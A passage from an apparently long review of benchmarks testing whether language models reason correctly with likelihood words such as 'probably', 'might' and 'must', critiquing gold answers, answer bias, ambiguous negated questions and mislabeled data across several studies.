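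Sileo and Moens were surprised that training on one set also improved scores on the others, and they called the gains substantial. Word preferences alone don't explain the gains between the one-hop and two-hop sets. The model trained on one-hop items got 81.6% of two-hop items right, about 22 points more than those preferences would give.

The transfer to and from UNLI is much weaker evidence. Training on one-hop or two-hop items raised RoBERTa's UNLI score from 53.2% to 61.2% and 62.3% respectively, almost exactly what word preferences would give (61% and 62%). The model may not have relied on those preferences, but the result gives no reason to think it had learned anything more general about what the words mean. Training on UNLI hardly changed RoBERTa's scores on the templated items, which went from 63.4% without any fine-tuning to 62.4% on one hop, and from 63.2% to 64.3% on two hops.

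The transfer from two hops to one hop also suggests that the model learned the form of the items. One-hop items use the same facts, hedges and three ways of combining, but with one fewer round. The human annotators found them easier than the two-hop items, but the model that scored 91.1% on two hops fell to 85.0% on one hop. It had apparently learned some patterns that only work for passages with a middle round, or for the mix of answers in the two-hop set.

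### Wrong methods that give right answers

A model that does read the items can also get many of them right with bad reasoning. The simplest shortcut uses only the conclusion and ignores the premises. "And" makes a conclusion less probable and "or" makes it more probable, so a model could choose the lower-probability word whenever it sees "and" and the higher-probability word whenever it sees "or both". Of the 71 published examples, 45 use one of these two forms, and the shortcut gives the right answer for 36 of those (80%).

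Another wrong method is to average the values of the two facts in the conclusion and choose the option nearest to the result, whether the facts are joined by "and", "or" or "xor". For the mouse and the rhino, the average of 20% and 70% is 45%, which is nearer to "we believe" (75%) than to "improbable" (10%). This method gets 52 of the 71 examples right and 17 wrong, with two ties. Something similar may explain RoBERTa's 63% before fine-tuning, since the model could score a word close to those in the premises higher than a distant one.

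Averaging works so well because the distractors are so far from the correct answers. If two facts are each "likely", the gold answer for both together is "about even". The most natural mistake is to repeat "likely", but that is only 20 points from "about even", too close to be used as the distractor. In one published item, the premises are "we believe" (75%) and "probable" (70%), so the probability of both is 52.5%. The options are "about even" and "impossible". A model that treats two probable facts as jointly probable will still choose "about even", so the item doesn't detect its error.

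Some items do catch these mistakes. In one, the premises are that Julius is probably a lion (70%) and that it is highly likely that John went to the hallway (90%), and the conclusion is that exactly one of these is true. The conclusion has a probability of 34%, so the gold answer is "probably not", and the distractor is "a very good chance". Averaging the two premises' probabilities gives 80%, which leads to the distractor, and so does reading "either ... or" as "at least one". A score on items like this one would measure reasoning much better than the overall average does, but Sileo and Moens don't report results by type of item.

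### Do the gold answers survive disagreement about the words?

People don't all give the words the same values, so Sileo and Moens checked how much this could affect the gold answers. They randomly changed the sampled probabilities by 20% and recalculated the conclusions. For 98% of items, the conclusion's probability changed by less than 40%.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because the right answer changes once the probability passes the halfway point between the gold word and the distractor. The two words are at least 40 points apart, so that point can be as little as 20 points from the gold word, and the calculated probability may already be partway there.

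The item with a probability of 35% shows how this can happen. Its premises are that Emily is unlikely to be a mouse (20%) and that John probably didn't go to the garden (a 25% chance that he did). The conclusion is that exactly one of two things is true, Emily being a mouse or John having gone to the garden. Suppose a reader puts both values 20 points higher, at 40% and 45%. The probability of the conclusion is then 0.40 + 0.45 − 2 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 49%. That is only 14 points higher, well within the limit of 40, but it is now nearer to "probably" (70%) than to "probably not" (25%). So the 98% doesn't show how many gold answers would stay the same. A more useful check would have counted how often the nearer option changed.

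Most items have wider gaps than this one, and the high human scores suggest that disagreement over the words rarely matters when there are only two options. It would matter much more if a model had to choose among all 19.

### Are the facts really independent?

ProbLog treats the three facts in each item as independent, although the items don't state this. The program that generates the items is supposed to ensure independence by choosing facts that share no subject, verb or object, but the published examples don't always follow this rule. Many use "is" in two or three facts, as in "Greg is green" and "Brian is gray", which is harmless. In one item, Sandra drops the milk and Mary grabs the milk. Those events could well be related, but the conclusion uses only one of them.

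For most items, independence is a natural assumption because the facts have no obvious link, such as Emily being a sheep and Bernhard being a frog. If the facts were linked, though, the correct answer could change even when the distractor is far from the gold answer. Suppose these two facts have probabilities of 70% and 75%. If they are independent, the probability that exactly one is true is 40%, and the gold answer is "about even". Without that assumption, the probability can be from 5% to 55%. At 5%, the distractor, "almost no chance", would be the better answer.

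The test has no way to credit a model for answering that it can't know how the facts are related, though this is a reasonable answer. Small models like RoBERTa could not give this answer, but a current chatbot might.

### Using the sets today

GPT-2 and RoBERTa are old models, tiny by current standards, and their scores don't show how the models of 2026 would do. HyperAI's leaderboard for this test, *Natural Language Inference On Probability*, listed only one result in November 2025, 48.5% for the RoBERTa trained on MNLI. That figure is the average of the model's three scores in the original paper.

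The Hugging Face description of the data, *probability_words_nli*, offers two formats. In the first, which Sileo and Moens used, the model chooses between two sentences. In the second, the model sees a single conclusion and judges whether it is valid. The labels for the second format are reversed in all 71 published examples. Conclusions with the right likelihood word are labeled "invalid", and those with the distractor are labeled "valid". Anyone who runs the test on a newer model needs to check for this error.

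The swapped labels make no difference to a model that learns them during fine-tuning, because it only has to tell two categories apart. But if a tester asks a chatbot whether each conclusion is valid and compares its replies with the label names, a model with perfect answers would score zero. The two-sentence format avoids this because it has separate columns for the right and the wrong sentence. It also works better for gold answers such as "impossible" for a probability of 0.2%, which a model would be right to reject if it judged each sentence alone.

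A model may also have trained on the test items, which have been public for years with their answers. Sileo and Moens recommend training language models on their sets to improve how the models handle likelihood words. A model that has trained on them may do well for the same reasons as the fine-tuned RoBERTa, so its developers can't call its score zero-shot. Changing the names and facts would not rule this out, because the templates and the mix of gold words would stay the same.

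## Do models accept the right inferences with "probably", "might" and "must"?

The strongest models usually accept valid inferences and reject invalid ones, even without step-by-step reasoning, as long as the question is clear. Many small models give the same answer, Yes or No, to almost every question. The tests don't need to assign numbers to the likelihood words, because the right answers don't depend on exact values.

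### Contradictory answers in 2024

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models, now all outdated, on inferences with "if", "might" and "must". Each question gave one or two statements and asked whether we can infer another from them, and the model had to answer with only yes or no. Each inference pattern came in 20 versions with ordinary content and 20 with invented words such as "flugel" and "zargled", which stop a model from relying on general knowledge. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and on the patterns that experts agree about, the models ranged from 45% for Code Llama 13B to 89.5% for Llama 3.1 405B.

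Almost all the models made two mistakes. The first, which even the best models made, was to infer from "your keys must be upstairs or downstairs" that either they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs. This doesn't follow, because you may not know which. The second was to infer from "might be upstairs" and "might be downstairs" that the keys "might be both". One item makes this second mistake look more reasonable than it is, because it describes an envelope that might be upstairs and might be under a bed, and the bed could be upstairs.

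Some of the models' answers also contradicted each other, which shows an error even where experts dispute the right answer. For example, models were given the premise that Fido is either inside or must be in the garden. Many agreed that Fido is inside if "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" was added, but not if "Fido might not be in the garden" was added. The same models accepted that "might not" implies "not must", so if they draw the conclusion from "not must", they also have to draw it from "might not". The GPT-4 models contradicted themselves in this way with and without step-by-step reasoning. Leading models often did so even when all the questions were asked in the same conversation, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

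One pattern also used "likely". Suppose the Lakers have a 60% chance of winning a basketball title, the Warriors 30% and the Celtics 10%. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win either, the Celtics will. It is also likely (70%) that the Warriors won't win. But it isn't likely that the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't, because the Warriors would then have a 75% chance. The models that did best overall all accepted this wrong conclusion when they answered directly, and most still accepted it at high rates after step-by-step reasoning.

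Holliday and colleagues found that replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" in the question made little difference. When they asked whether the form of argument was "logically valid", some models accepted fewer fallacies but also fewer valid inferences. Those models had become more likely to answer No, and a test that contained only fallacies would have made this look like better reasoning.

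### Thirteen patterns with "probably"

Holliday and colleagues left "probably" for later work, and Hasan and colleagues studied it in July 2026. Their questions cover 13 inference patterns. Ten are valid, such as the steps from "must" to "probably" and from "probably" to "might". The three invalid ones go from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certain", and from two separately probable facts to the claim that both are probably true together. Two of the patterns have two templates each, for 15 templates in total.

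Every template has five question forms, each with an affirmative and a negated version. For a valid conclusion, the gold answer is Yes in the affirmative version and No in the negated one. For an invalid conclusion, the answers are reversed. The table gives the accuracy of all 29 models together.

| Affirmative question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that ...? | 71.0% | Is it false that ...? | 58.4% |
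| Is it correct that ...? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that ...? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that ...? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that ...? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that ...? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that ...? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that ...? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that ...? | 29.2% |

The models range from tiny open ones, such as Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, to Claude Opus 4.7. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, including in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and set GPT-oss to its lowest reasoning level. They counted only the first word of each answer. The scores therefore reflect immediate answers, even for DeepSeek-R1, which was built to reason first.

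### Answer bias and the competence floor

A model that answers Yes to every question scores 50% on this test, because each affirmative question has a negated twin with the opposite gold answer. On the affirmative questions alone it would score 73%, since eleven of the fifteen templates are valid. An ordinary accuracy score can therefore hide that a model isn't using the premises.

Hasan and colleagues expose this by splitting the questions into four groups, according to whether the inference is valid and whether the question is negated. They average the two groups whose gold answer is Yes, and the two whose gold answer is No, and then calculate:

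answer bias = accuracy on Yes items − accuracy on No items

competence floor = the lower of the two accuracies

A model that always answers Yes has a bias of +1, one that always answers No has a bias of −1, and both have a floor of 0. A model that picks Yes or No at random with equal probability has a bias of about 0 and a floor of about 0.5.

Qwen3 0.6B shows why the floor is useful. It answers Yes to nearly every question, but its overall accuracy of 54.8% is slightly better than guessing and doesn't reveal this bias. It got 99.7% of the affirmative questions about valid inferences right, and 87.8% of the negated questions about invalid ones. The gold answer is Yes in both groups, so its accuracy on Yes items is 93.8%. In the two groups where the gold answer is No, it got 16.0% and 3.0% right, an average of 9.5%. Its bias is therefore +0.84 and its floor is 0.095.

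The next table gives the four groups for eight of the 29 models, with the gold answer in brackets.

| Model | Valid, affirmative (Yes) | Valid, negated (No) | Invalid, affirmative (No) | Invalid, negated (Yes) | Bias | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 | −0.20 | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 49.1 | +0.10 | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | −0.25 | 0.570 |
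| GPT-oss 120B | 72.7 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 32.6 | −0.32 | 0.526 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 43.5 | 50.4 | 54.4 | +0.03 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 23.9 | −0.34 | 0.455 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 40.6 | 86.3 | 90.9 | 16.9 | −0.60 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 | +0.84 | 0.095 |

Only nine of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5, and eleven are below 0.3. Hasan and colleagues conclude that language models in general don't make these basic inferences consistently and are unsuitable for answering questions that depend on combining such statements.

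That verdict fits Qwen3 0.6B, but the middle of the table looks wrong. Llama 3.1 8B is close to chance in all four groups, yet it has a higher floor than GPT-5.4 mini, which is right at least two-thirds of the time in three of them. GPT-5.4 mini's floor is low because it does badly on negated questions about invalid inferences. All nine models above 0.5 also scored below chance in that group, so either the best models share a strange weakness or something is wrong with the questions.

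### What does "Does it not follow?" ask?

Part of the trouble is that questions like "Does it not follow that Savir might come?" are ambiguous in English. Read literally, the question means "Does the conclusion fail to follow?" More often, it is rhetorical and means "Surely it follows?", and a person who agrees says Yes. The gold answers are based on the literal reading, so a model that says Yes because the conclusion follows is scored as wrong.

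The 29.2% accuracy on "Does it not follow?" is good evidence that many models use the rhetorical reading. A model that couldn't distinguish valid from invalid inferences would be right about half the time. Accuracy well below that usually means the model can distinguish them but is answering a different question. If the gold answers followed the rhetorical reading, accuracy would be about 70% (allowing for a few answers that were neither Yes nor No), close to the 67.7% for "Does it follow?". The drop is also largest in strong models. Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each score at least 60 points lower on "Does it not follow?" than on the other negated questions.

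Hasan and colleagues also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy again fell, from 52.3% to 33.6%, and by much more in some models.

| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect", "invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct", "not valid" | Yes answers with "incorrect", "invalid" | Yes answers with "not correct", "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
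| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |

Four of the fifteen templates are invalid, so on the literal reading Yes is the right answer to 27% of these questions. On the rhetorical reading it is right for the other 73%, and the three models' shares of Yes answers to the "not" questions are much closer to 73% than to 27%. On the rhetorical reading, Sonnet would get 82.5% of the "not" questions right, a higher score than it gets on the questions with "incorrect" and "invalid".

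Hasan and colleagues point out the ambiguity and say they chose wordings such as "Is it false that" to avoid it. But they also describe the "not" questions as semantically identical to the others, and their floor includes the "Does it not follow?" items. Accuracy on "Is it not probable that Savir will come?" was 56.5%, in line with the other negated questions, which counts against the rhetorical explanation because this form invites the same reading. The models evidently don't treat every "not" in a question alike, and it isn't clear why they handle this one better.

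### When the premise leaves the answer open

Another problem with negated questions about invalid inferences is that the premise often leaves the conclusion open. If Savir might come, a reader could reasonably answer No to "Is it false that Savir will probably come?", but the gold answer is Yes. "Is it invalid to conclude that Savir will probably come?" avoids this problem because it is only about whether the conclusion follows from the premise.

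To see how much this matters, we can work out the score of a careful reader who never makes an error of logic. This reader answers every affirmative question correctly and says No when asked whether an open conclusion is false, incorrect or not probable. The exception is a question such as "Is it false that it is certain?" after "Savir will probably come", where Yes is natural because people who say "probably" usually aren't certain. The reader takes "Does it not follow?" to mean "Surely it follows?".

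Four invalid templates with five question forms give 20 combinations in the negated group. The careful reader agrees with the gold answer in the four that use "invalid to conclude" and in three more about certainty, which makes 7 out of 20, or 35%. Accuracy on Yes items is then (100 + 35) / 2 = 67.5%, and the floor is 0.675. Gemma 4 31B also has a floor of 0.675, the highest of any model in the test.

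Gemma 4 31B scored close to the careful reader in all four groups. The careful reader would score 100, 80, 100 and 35%, and the model scored 98, 76, 98 and 37%. The next table compares scores by question form, combining affirmative and negated versions.

| Question form | Careful reader | Gemma 4 31B | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True / false | 90 | 85 | 82 | 83 |
| Correct / incorrect | 90 | 87 | 80 | 82 |
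| Probable / not probable | 90 | 88 | 74 | 78 |
| Valid / invalid to conclude | 100 | 100 | 88 | 84 |
| Follows / does not follow | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 |

Matching totals don't prove that Gemma gave the careful reader's answer to each item, and the exact tie on the floor is partly luck. Still, when asked whether a conclusion is valid, Gemma got practically every item right in all 13 patterns, affirmative or negated, without step-by-step reasoning. It's hard to see how a model could do that without understanding "probably".

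The gold answers also help explain which patterns look hardest. The careful reader would get 60% on the step from "might" to "probably" and on the step from two probable facts to both, and 90% on every other pattern. The 29 models also have their lowest accuracy on these two patterns, at 44.7% and 42.8%, compared with 54% to 74% on the other eleven.

A simple way to avoid both problems is to use only the affirmative questions and take the lower of the two accuracies. This still catches models that always say Yes, and the gold answers are much easier to defend.

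| Model | Published floor | Floor on affirmative questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.586 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.594 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.614 | 0.735 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.526 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.473 | 0.652 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 0.648 |

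Only these ten models score above 0.5 on this measure. Their average rises from 0.57 to 0.76, and Sonnet 4.6 drops from second place to tenth.

### How the researchers defend the gold answers

Hasan and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They accept that two of the ten valid patterns rest on assumptions that a competent reasoner could dispute. One is the step from "if A, then B" to "B is at least as likely as A", and the other is the step from "probably A" to "not probably not A". Without those two patterns, nine models still score above 0.5, and none of their scores changes by more than 0.03. With only the three invalid patterns and the four most basic valid ones, ten models score above 0.5.

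They also calculated the floor from affirmative questions alone. This version correlates strongly with the full floor (r = 0.90). Ten models again score above 0.5, and the most biased models remain at the bottom, so they conclude that negation reveals the bias but doesn't cause it.

This is a good defence of the claim that many models have a strong answer bias. Qwen3 0.6B rejected only 3% of the invalid inferences in the affirmative questions, which is wrong on any theory of "probably". The defence is weaker for the claim that even the best models barely beat chance, because the problem there is the questions, and dropping disputed patterns doesn't fix them. Everyone agrees that "probably" doesn't follow from "might", but that doesn't settle whether the right answer to "Is it false that it is probable?" is Yes. Switching to the affirmative questions barely changes the number of models that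 score above 0.5, but it raises Gemma 4 31B's score from 0.675 to 0.977.

Hasan and colleagues did not test people on the questions, and they name an expert or human baseline as the natural next step. That baseline would show how people interpret "Does it not follow?".

### Two people at a party, or one person at an event

Hasan and colleagues use two wordings to test whether models wrongly conclude that two things are probably both true because each is probable. In one, Savir will probably be at the party and so will Ashwin. In the other, it is probable that Savir will attend the event and probable that he will give a presentation. They regard the logic as the same in both, but on the affirmative questions the models correctly rejected the conclusion an average of 52% of the time for two people and 39% for two activities. Between the first wording and the second, the rejection rate fell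 from 100% to 4% for Qwen3 14B, from 51% to 0% for Qwen3 8B, and from 96.5% to 56.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

But attending and giving a presentation may not be separate facts. If Savir gives a presentation at the event, Savir is at the event. "Savir will attend and give a presentation" is then exactly as probable as "Savir will give a presentation", which is probable according to the premise, so on this reading it is right to accept the conclusion. The items don't state that the presentation is part of the event, but most readers would assume it. A model that rejects the conclusion for two guests and accepts it for the presentation may therefore be using its knowledge of events sensibly rather than being misled by the wording.

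Gemma 4 31B and Opus 4.7 rejected the conclusion at least 99% of the time in both wordings. They seem to have judged the form of the argument and ignored what presentations involve. Taking that into account would also be defensible, so these items can't show which models reason well. The items about two people are a better test, and the smaller models often did badly on them. Aya Expanse 8B and Mistral 7B never rejected the conclusion.

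### Errors that no reading excuses

Some models still reject an inference that holds under any meaning of "probable". If it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both be at the party, then it is probable that Savir will be there. Most models accept this almost every time. In the affirmative questions, GPT-5.4 mini accepted it only 23% of the time when asked about Savir, the first name, and 66% when asked about Ashwin, the second. Opus 4.7 accepted it 82% of the time for the first name and 95% for the second. The order of the names shouldn't affect the answer.

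Sonnet 4.6 errs in the other direction, rejecting only 64.8% of the invalid inferences in the affirmative questions. It scored 96.5% and 56.5% on the two conjunction templates, so it must have averaged about 53% on the other two, which go from "might" to "probably" and from "probably" to "certain". Its 99.4% on valid inferences is less impressive given how many invalid ones it failed to reject.

Larger models mostly have higher floors. In the Qwen3 family, the floor rises from 0.095 for the 0.6B model to 0.594 for the 32B model, with a small dip at 14B. In Gemma 4, it rises with each larger model, from 0.233 to 0.675. In Gemma 3, however, the smallest model has a floor of 0.413 and the next one up only 0.133. The smallest model got exactly half of all questions right, so it was probably guessing without favouring either answer, while the next one nearly always answered Yes.

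It is doubtful that DeepSeek-R1 becomes more biased with size, as it appears to, because its 7B version gave neither Yes nor No to 61.5% of the questions, and missing answers keep the measured bias low. For 23 of the 29 models, scores with names of any nationality were within 4.7 points of scores with the letters X and Y. DeepSeek-R1 7B was the main exception, doing 13 to 34 points worse with names. Its share of unusable answers ranged from 46% for Indian names to 87% for Japanese ones, but when it did answer, it was right 51% to 57% of the time whatever the nationality. Men's and women's names differed by 0.6 points on average, and replacing the party with a meeting or a celebration changed a typical model's score by about 3 points. Hasan and colleagues report biased responses on all these axes, but apart from DeepSeek-R1 7B, the effects are tiny compared with those of the question's wording.

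### "May" and "must" in short stories

An answer bias can also appear when a model chooses a word instead of Yes or No. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested eight open models on 150 short templated stories. In a typical story, somebody hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. The toy "must" be in the blue box if the story rules out red and green, but "may" be there if it rules out only red. Each story comes in both versions, and paired accuracy counts a pair only if the model gets both right.

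| Model | Accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

Qwen2 7B got both versions right in 2.4% of pairs. Its accuracy was 51.2%, so it must have got exactly one version right in practically all the other pairs. This means that it chose the same kind of word whether or not the story settled the matter. The paired score detects this in the same way as the competence floor does.

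All four model families did better on the stories that call for "must" than on those that call for "may", so they tended to overstate what the evidence showed. Overstating is the more worrying error. "The toy must be in the blue box" is false when the toy could just as well be in the green one, whereas "The toy may be in the blue box" is still true, though weaker than it could be, when the other boxes are ruled out.

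Li and colleagues tested only models, but they cite an earlier study of children that used a similar hiding game. The adult control group in that study scored 97% to 100%, and the best of these models, already two generations old, came close to that.

### With step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed results in older models. In the 2024 test with "if", "might" and "must", it raised the scores of all 29 models, by up to 21.5 points. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found little benefit for single-step inferences, such as from "It is not certain that the economy will recover quickly" to "The economy might not recover quickly". Of five models from 2024, only Llama 3.3 70B improved on these, from 91.7% to 95.6%. The other four lost between 2 and 9 points, often because they made a mistake in an intermediate step. On arguments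 with two premises, which take more working out, GPT-4o rose from 63% to 77%, but the smaller Phi-4 fell from 75% to 66%.

Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt told them to. Newer models have a trained reasoning mode, and the closest evidence on its effect comes from *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026), which tests reasoning about necessity and possibility in formal logic. This logic describes what is possible as a set of situations, or "worlds", that can be reached from one another. The model reads a rule about these worlds, a premise and a conclusion. Each problem has two versions that differ only in the rule, and changing the rule changes the right answer.

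In a simplified case, every object that exists now has been verified in every situation we could reach. If the rule says that new objects can't appear, it follows that all the objects in each of those situations have been verified. This doesn't follow if the rule says only that objects can't disappear, because a situation might contain a new, unverified object.

A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. Always giving the same answer scores 0%, random guessing scores 25%, and the best strategy based only on the rule scores 50%.

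| Model | Both versions right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, direct answer | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct answer | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct answer | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct answer | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct answer | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 88.1% |

On the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers changed correctly with the rule in 4.4% of pairs when it answered directly and 88.1% with reasoning. Sonnet 5's score is low partly because more than a quarter of its pairs contained an answer that wasn't a clean Yes or No. It got 90% of the remaining pairs right.

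A test of abstract worlds is quite different from "Savir will probably be at the party", but in both cases a model that answers poorly without reasoning may be able to solve the problem easily if it can reason first. The questions with "probably" are simpler than the ones about abstract worlds, so reasoning could well help there too.

GPT-5's numerical judgments also suggest that a reasoning model can handle basic probability. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave it questions about the 2020 American election that 553 people had answered before the vote, such as how likely Trump was to win Ohio, or Biden to win both Ohio and Missouri. They used the model's default reasoning level, which is medium. GPT-5 answered 78 questions in the role of each person, based on their age, sex, education and home state, with access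 to only its last seven answers.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the sum of "Trump wins" and "Biden wins" | 24.8 points | under 0.01 points |
| Average error in the sum of all four outcomes for two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

Both sums should be 100%. The first is easy to get right because the six questions about single states came first and their answers were all among the seven the model could see, so it could subtract an earlier answer from 100. The sum over four outcomes is more impressive. GPT-5 still rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts in nearly a fifth of cases, but almost never as more probable than both. Knowledge of the election result doesn't explain its good performance, since it made fewer of these errors (12.9%)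 when the questions were about unnamed candidates in 2028.

The two studies are compatible, although Hasan and colleagues say their results contradict the idea that GPT-5 has a consistent grasp of probability. The closest model they tested was the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which had to answer Yes or No without working anything out first. The studies also looked for different errors. A model that puts two facts at 60% each and both together at 55% has broken no rule of probability, but it would be wrong to conclude that both are probable merely because each one is. Coherent percentages also don't show how GPT-5 would interpret the question "Does it not follow?".

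Nobody seems to have tested the "probably" questions on a model with reasoning switched on, or on any model newer than Opus 4.7. Reasoning might remove clear mistakes, such as GPT-5.4 mini rejecting the inference from "both guests will probably come" to "Savir will probably come". It might not raise the published competence floor much, because thinking harder about "Is it false that Savir will probably come?" could make a model more likely to conclude that "might" leaves the matter open, and so to give the answer that the test counts as wrong.

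## Can models work out a probability from many hedged premises?

Models from 2024 mostly couldn't work out a probability from many hedged premises. When given dozens of premises with percentages, GPT-4 Turbo worked out the exact answer about a third of the time. When words replaced the percentages, its estimates were further off than if it had always answered 50%. Newer reasoning models do well on small sets of numerical premises, but nobody seems to have tested them on large sets of hedged ones.

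### Rain, street cleaning and a wet street

When a problem has many facts, a tester has to specify which facts depend on which. A Bayesian network does this with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each fact also has a table showing how probable it is, given its direct causes.

Schrader and colleagues explain the idea with a street that may be wet because of rain or because of a cleaning machine. They don't attach numbers to it, so the percentages below are the medians from the 123-person survey:

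- It is unlikely that it rained (20%).
- There is little chance that a machine cleaned the street (10%).
- If it rained, it is almost certain that the street is wet (95%).
- If only the machine came, it is highly likely that the street is wet (90%).
- If neither happened, it is highly unlikely that the street is wet (5%).

No arrow connects rain and cleaning, so they are independent, and we can multiply their probabilities.

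| Rain | Cleaning | Probability | Wet in this case | Both this case and wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Yes | No | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| No | No | 72% | 5% | 3.6% |

To reason from cause to effect, suppose we know that the machine came. The two rows with cleaning have a total probability of 10%. Cleaning and a wet street occur together in 9.1% of all cases, so the probability that the street is wet is 9.1% / 10% = 91%.

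We can also reason from effect to cause. The last column adds up to 29.8%, and rain accounts for 19 points of that, so seeing a wet street raises the probability of rain from 20% to 64%. It also raises the probability of cleaning from 10% to 31%.

If we then learn that it did rain, the probability of cleaning falls back to 10% (1.9 out of 19). The rain explains the wet street, so we no longer have a reason to suspect the machine. Researchers call this "explaining away". Rain and cleaning are independent until we learn that the street is wet. After that, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely, and a model that keeps multiplying their original probabilities will get the wrong answer.

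### Thirty networks in two versions

QUITE is the largest test of this kind of reasoning with likelihood words. Schrader and colleagues took 14 published networks from fields such as medicine, car insurance and weather forecasting, and split the large ones to get 30 networks in total. The median number of premises per network is 34 and the maximum is 119. Many variables have more than two possible values, such as an enzyme level that can be in any of three ranges.

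A program first wrote each premise from a template. Mixtral, an open language model, then rewrote most of them in more varied English, once with the probabilities as percentages and once with them in words. For example, a 2% chance that a car owner has a "psychopathic" attitude to risk became "almost no chance".

The program usually picked the word whose survey median was nearest to the percentage, choosing at random between tied words. In 10% of cases it picked the second-nearest word, to imitate differences between speakers. Schrader and colleagues made an exception for percentages from about 38% to 45%, which they changed to "probably not" because "about even" seemed too high.

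This method works less well for variables with several values. If four values have probabilities of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the nearest words are "unlikely" for the first two and "probably not" for the last two. The median probabilities for those words add up to 90%, but the total should be 100% because one of the four values must be true. A reader has to notice this and adjust the numbers. When all the values were equally probable, Schrader and colleagues wrote "equally likely" by hand.

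One of the researchers spent months checking and correcting the premises. Two others, who hadn't worked on the text, then examined 200 premises from each version and found that 96.5% of the numerical premises and 94% of the worded ones were correct. The ten networks in the test set have 27 premises on average, so at a 6% error rate, a typical network would contain one or two faulty worded premises, though a given question may not depend on them.

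The test set has 230 questions. Each one gives the model all the premises of a network and one or more observations (for example, that an accident was mild), then asks for the probability of something else. The gold answer is a percentage calculated from the original numbers, even when the model is given only words.

### The cost of replacing numbers with words

Schrader and colleagues report how many answers are exactly right and how far off the answers are. They measure the second with the root mean square error (RMSE), which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Two errors of 10 and 50 points have an ordinary average of 30 but an RMSE of 36, because squaring gives large errors more weight. An RMSE of 0.363 means a typical error of about 36 percentage points. If a model gives no usable answer, they count it as an answer of 50%.

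| Method | Exact, with percentages | Exact, with words | RMSE, with percentages | RMSE, with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 50% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 7.0% | 2.2% | 0.521 | 0.493 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, zero-shot | 9.6% | 3.5% | 0.441 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 36.7% | 5.7% | 0.304 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, causal step-by-step prompt | 37.1% | 8.7% | 0.326 | 0.341 |
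| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to answer | 21.5% | 3.6% | 0.327 | 0.344 |

When the premises expressed probabilities in words and the prompt gave no extra help, GPT-4 Turbo did worse than always answering 50%. It also did worse than when it had no premises and had to guess from the question and observations, which gave an RMSE of 0.361. The causal prompt, with instructions to set out the network, identify the type of question and calculate step by step, lowered its RMSE with words to 0.341, only slightly better than with no premises.

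Schrader and colleagues also found that the language models did reasonably well from cause to effect but failed in the other two directions. They suspect that the models had learned to favor causal explanations because people more often write about causes and effects in that order. A simpler explanation is that questions from cause to effect can be easier. A single premise states the answer to "How likely is the street to be wet if it rained?", while answering "How likely is it that it rained if the street is wet?" requires all five premises. Comparing questions that require the same number of premises would help to separate these explanations.

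### Why an exact answer is too much to ask

The fall from 36.7% to 5.7% looks like a collapse in reasoning, but even a perfect reasoner would miss many of the gold answers when given only words. The smallest network in QUITE shows why. Its premises describe patients who may have gallstones, flatulence and raised levels of the enzyme amylase:

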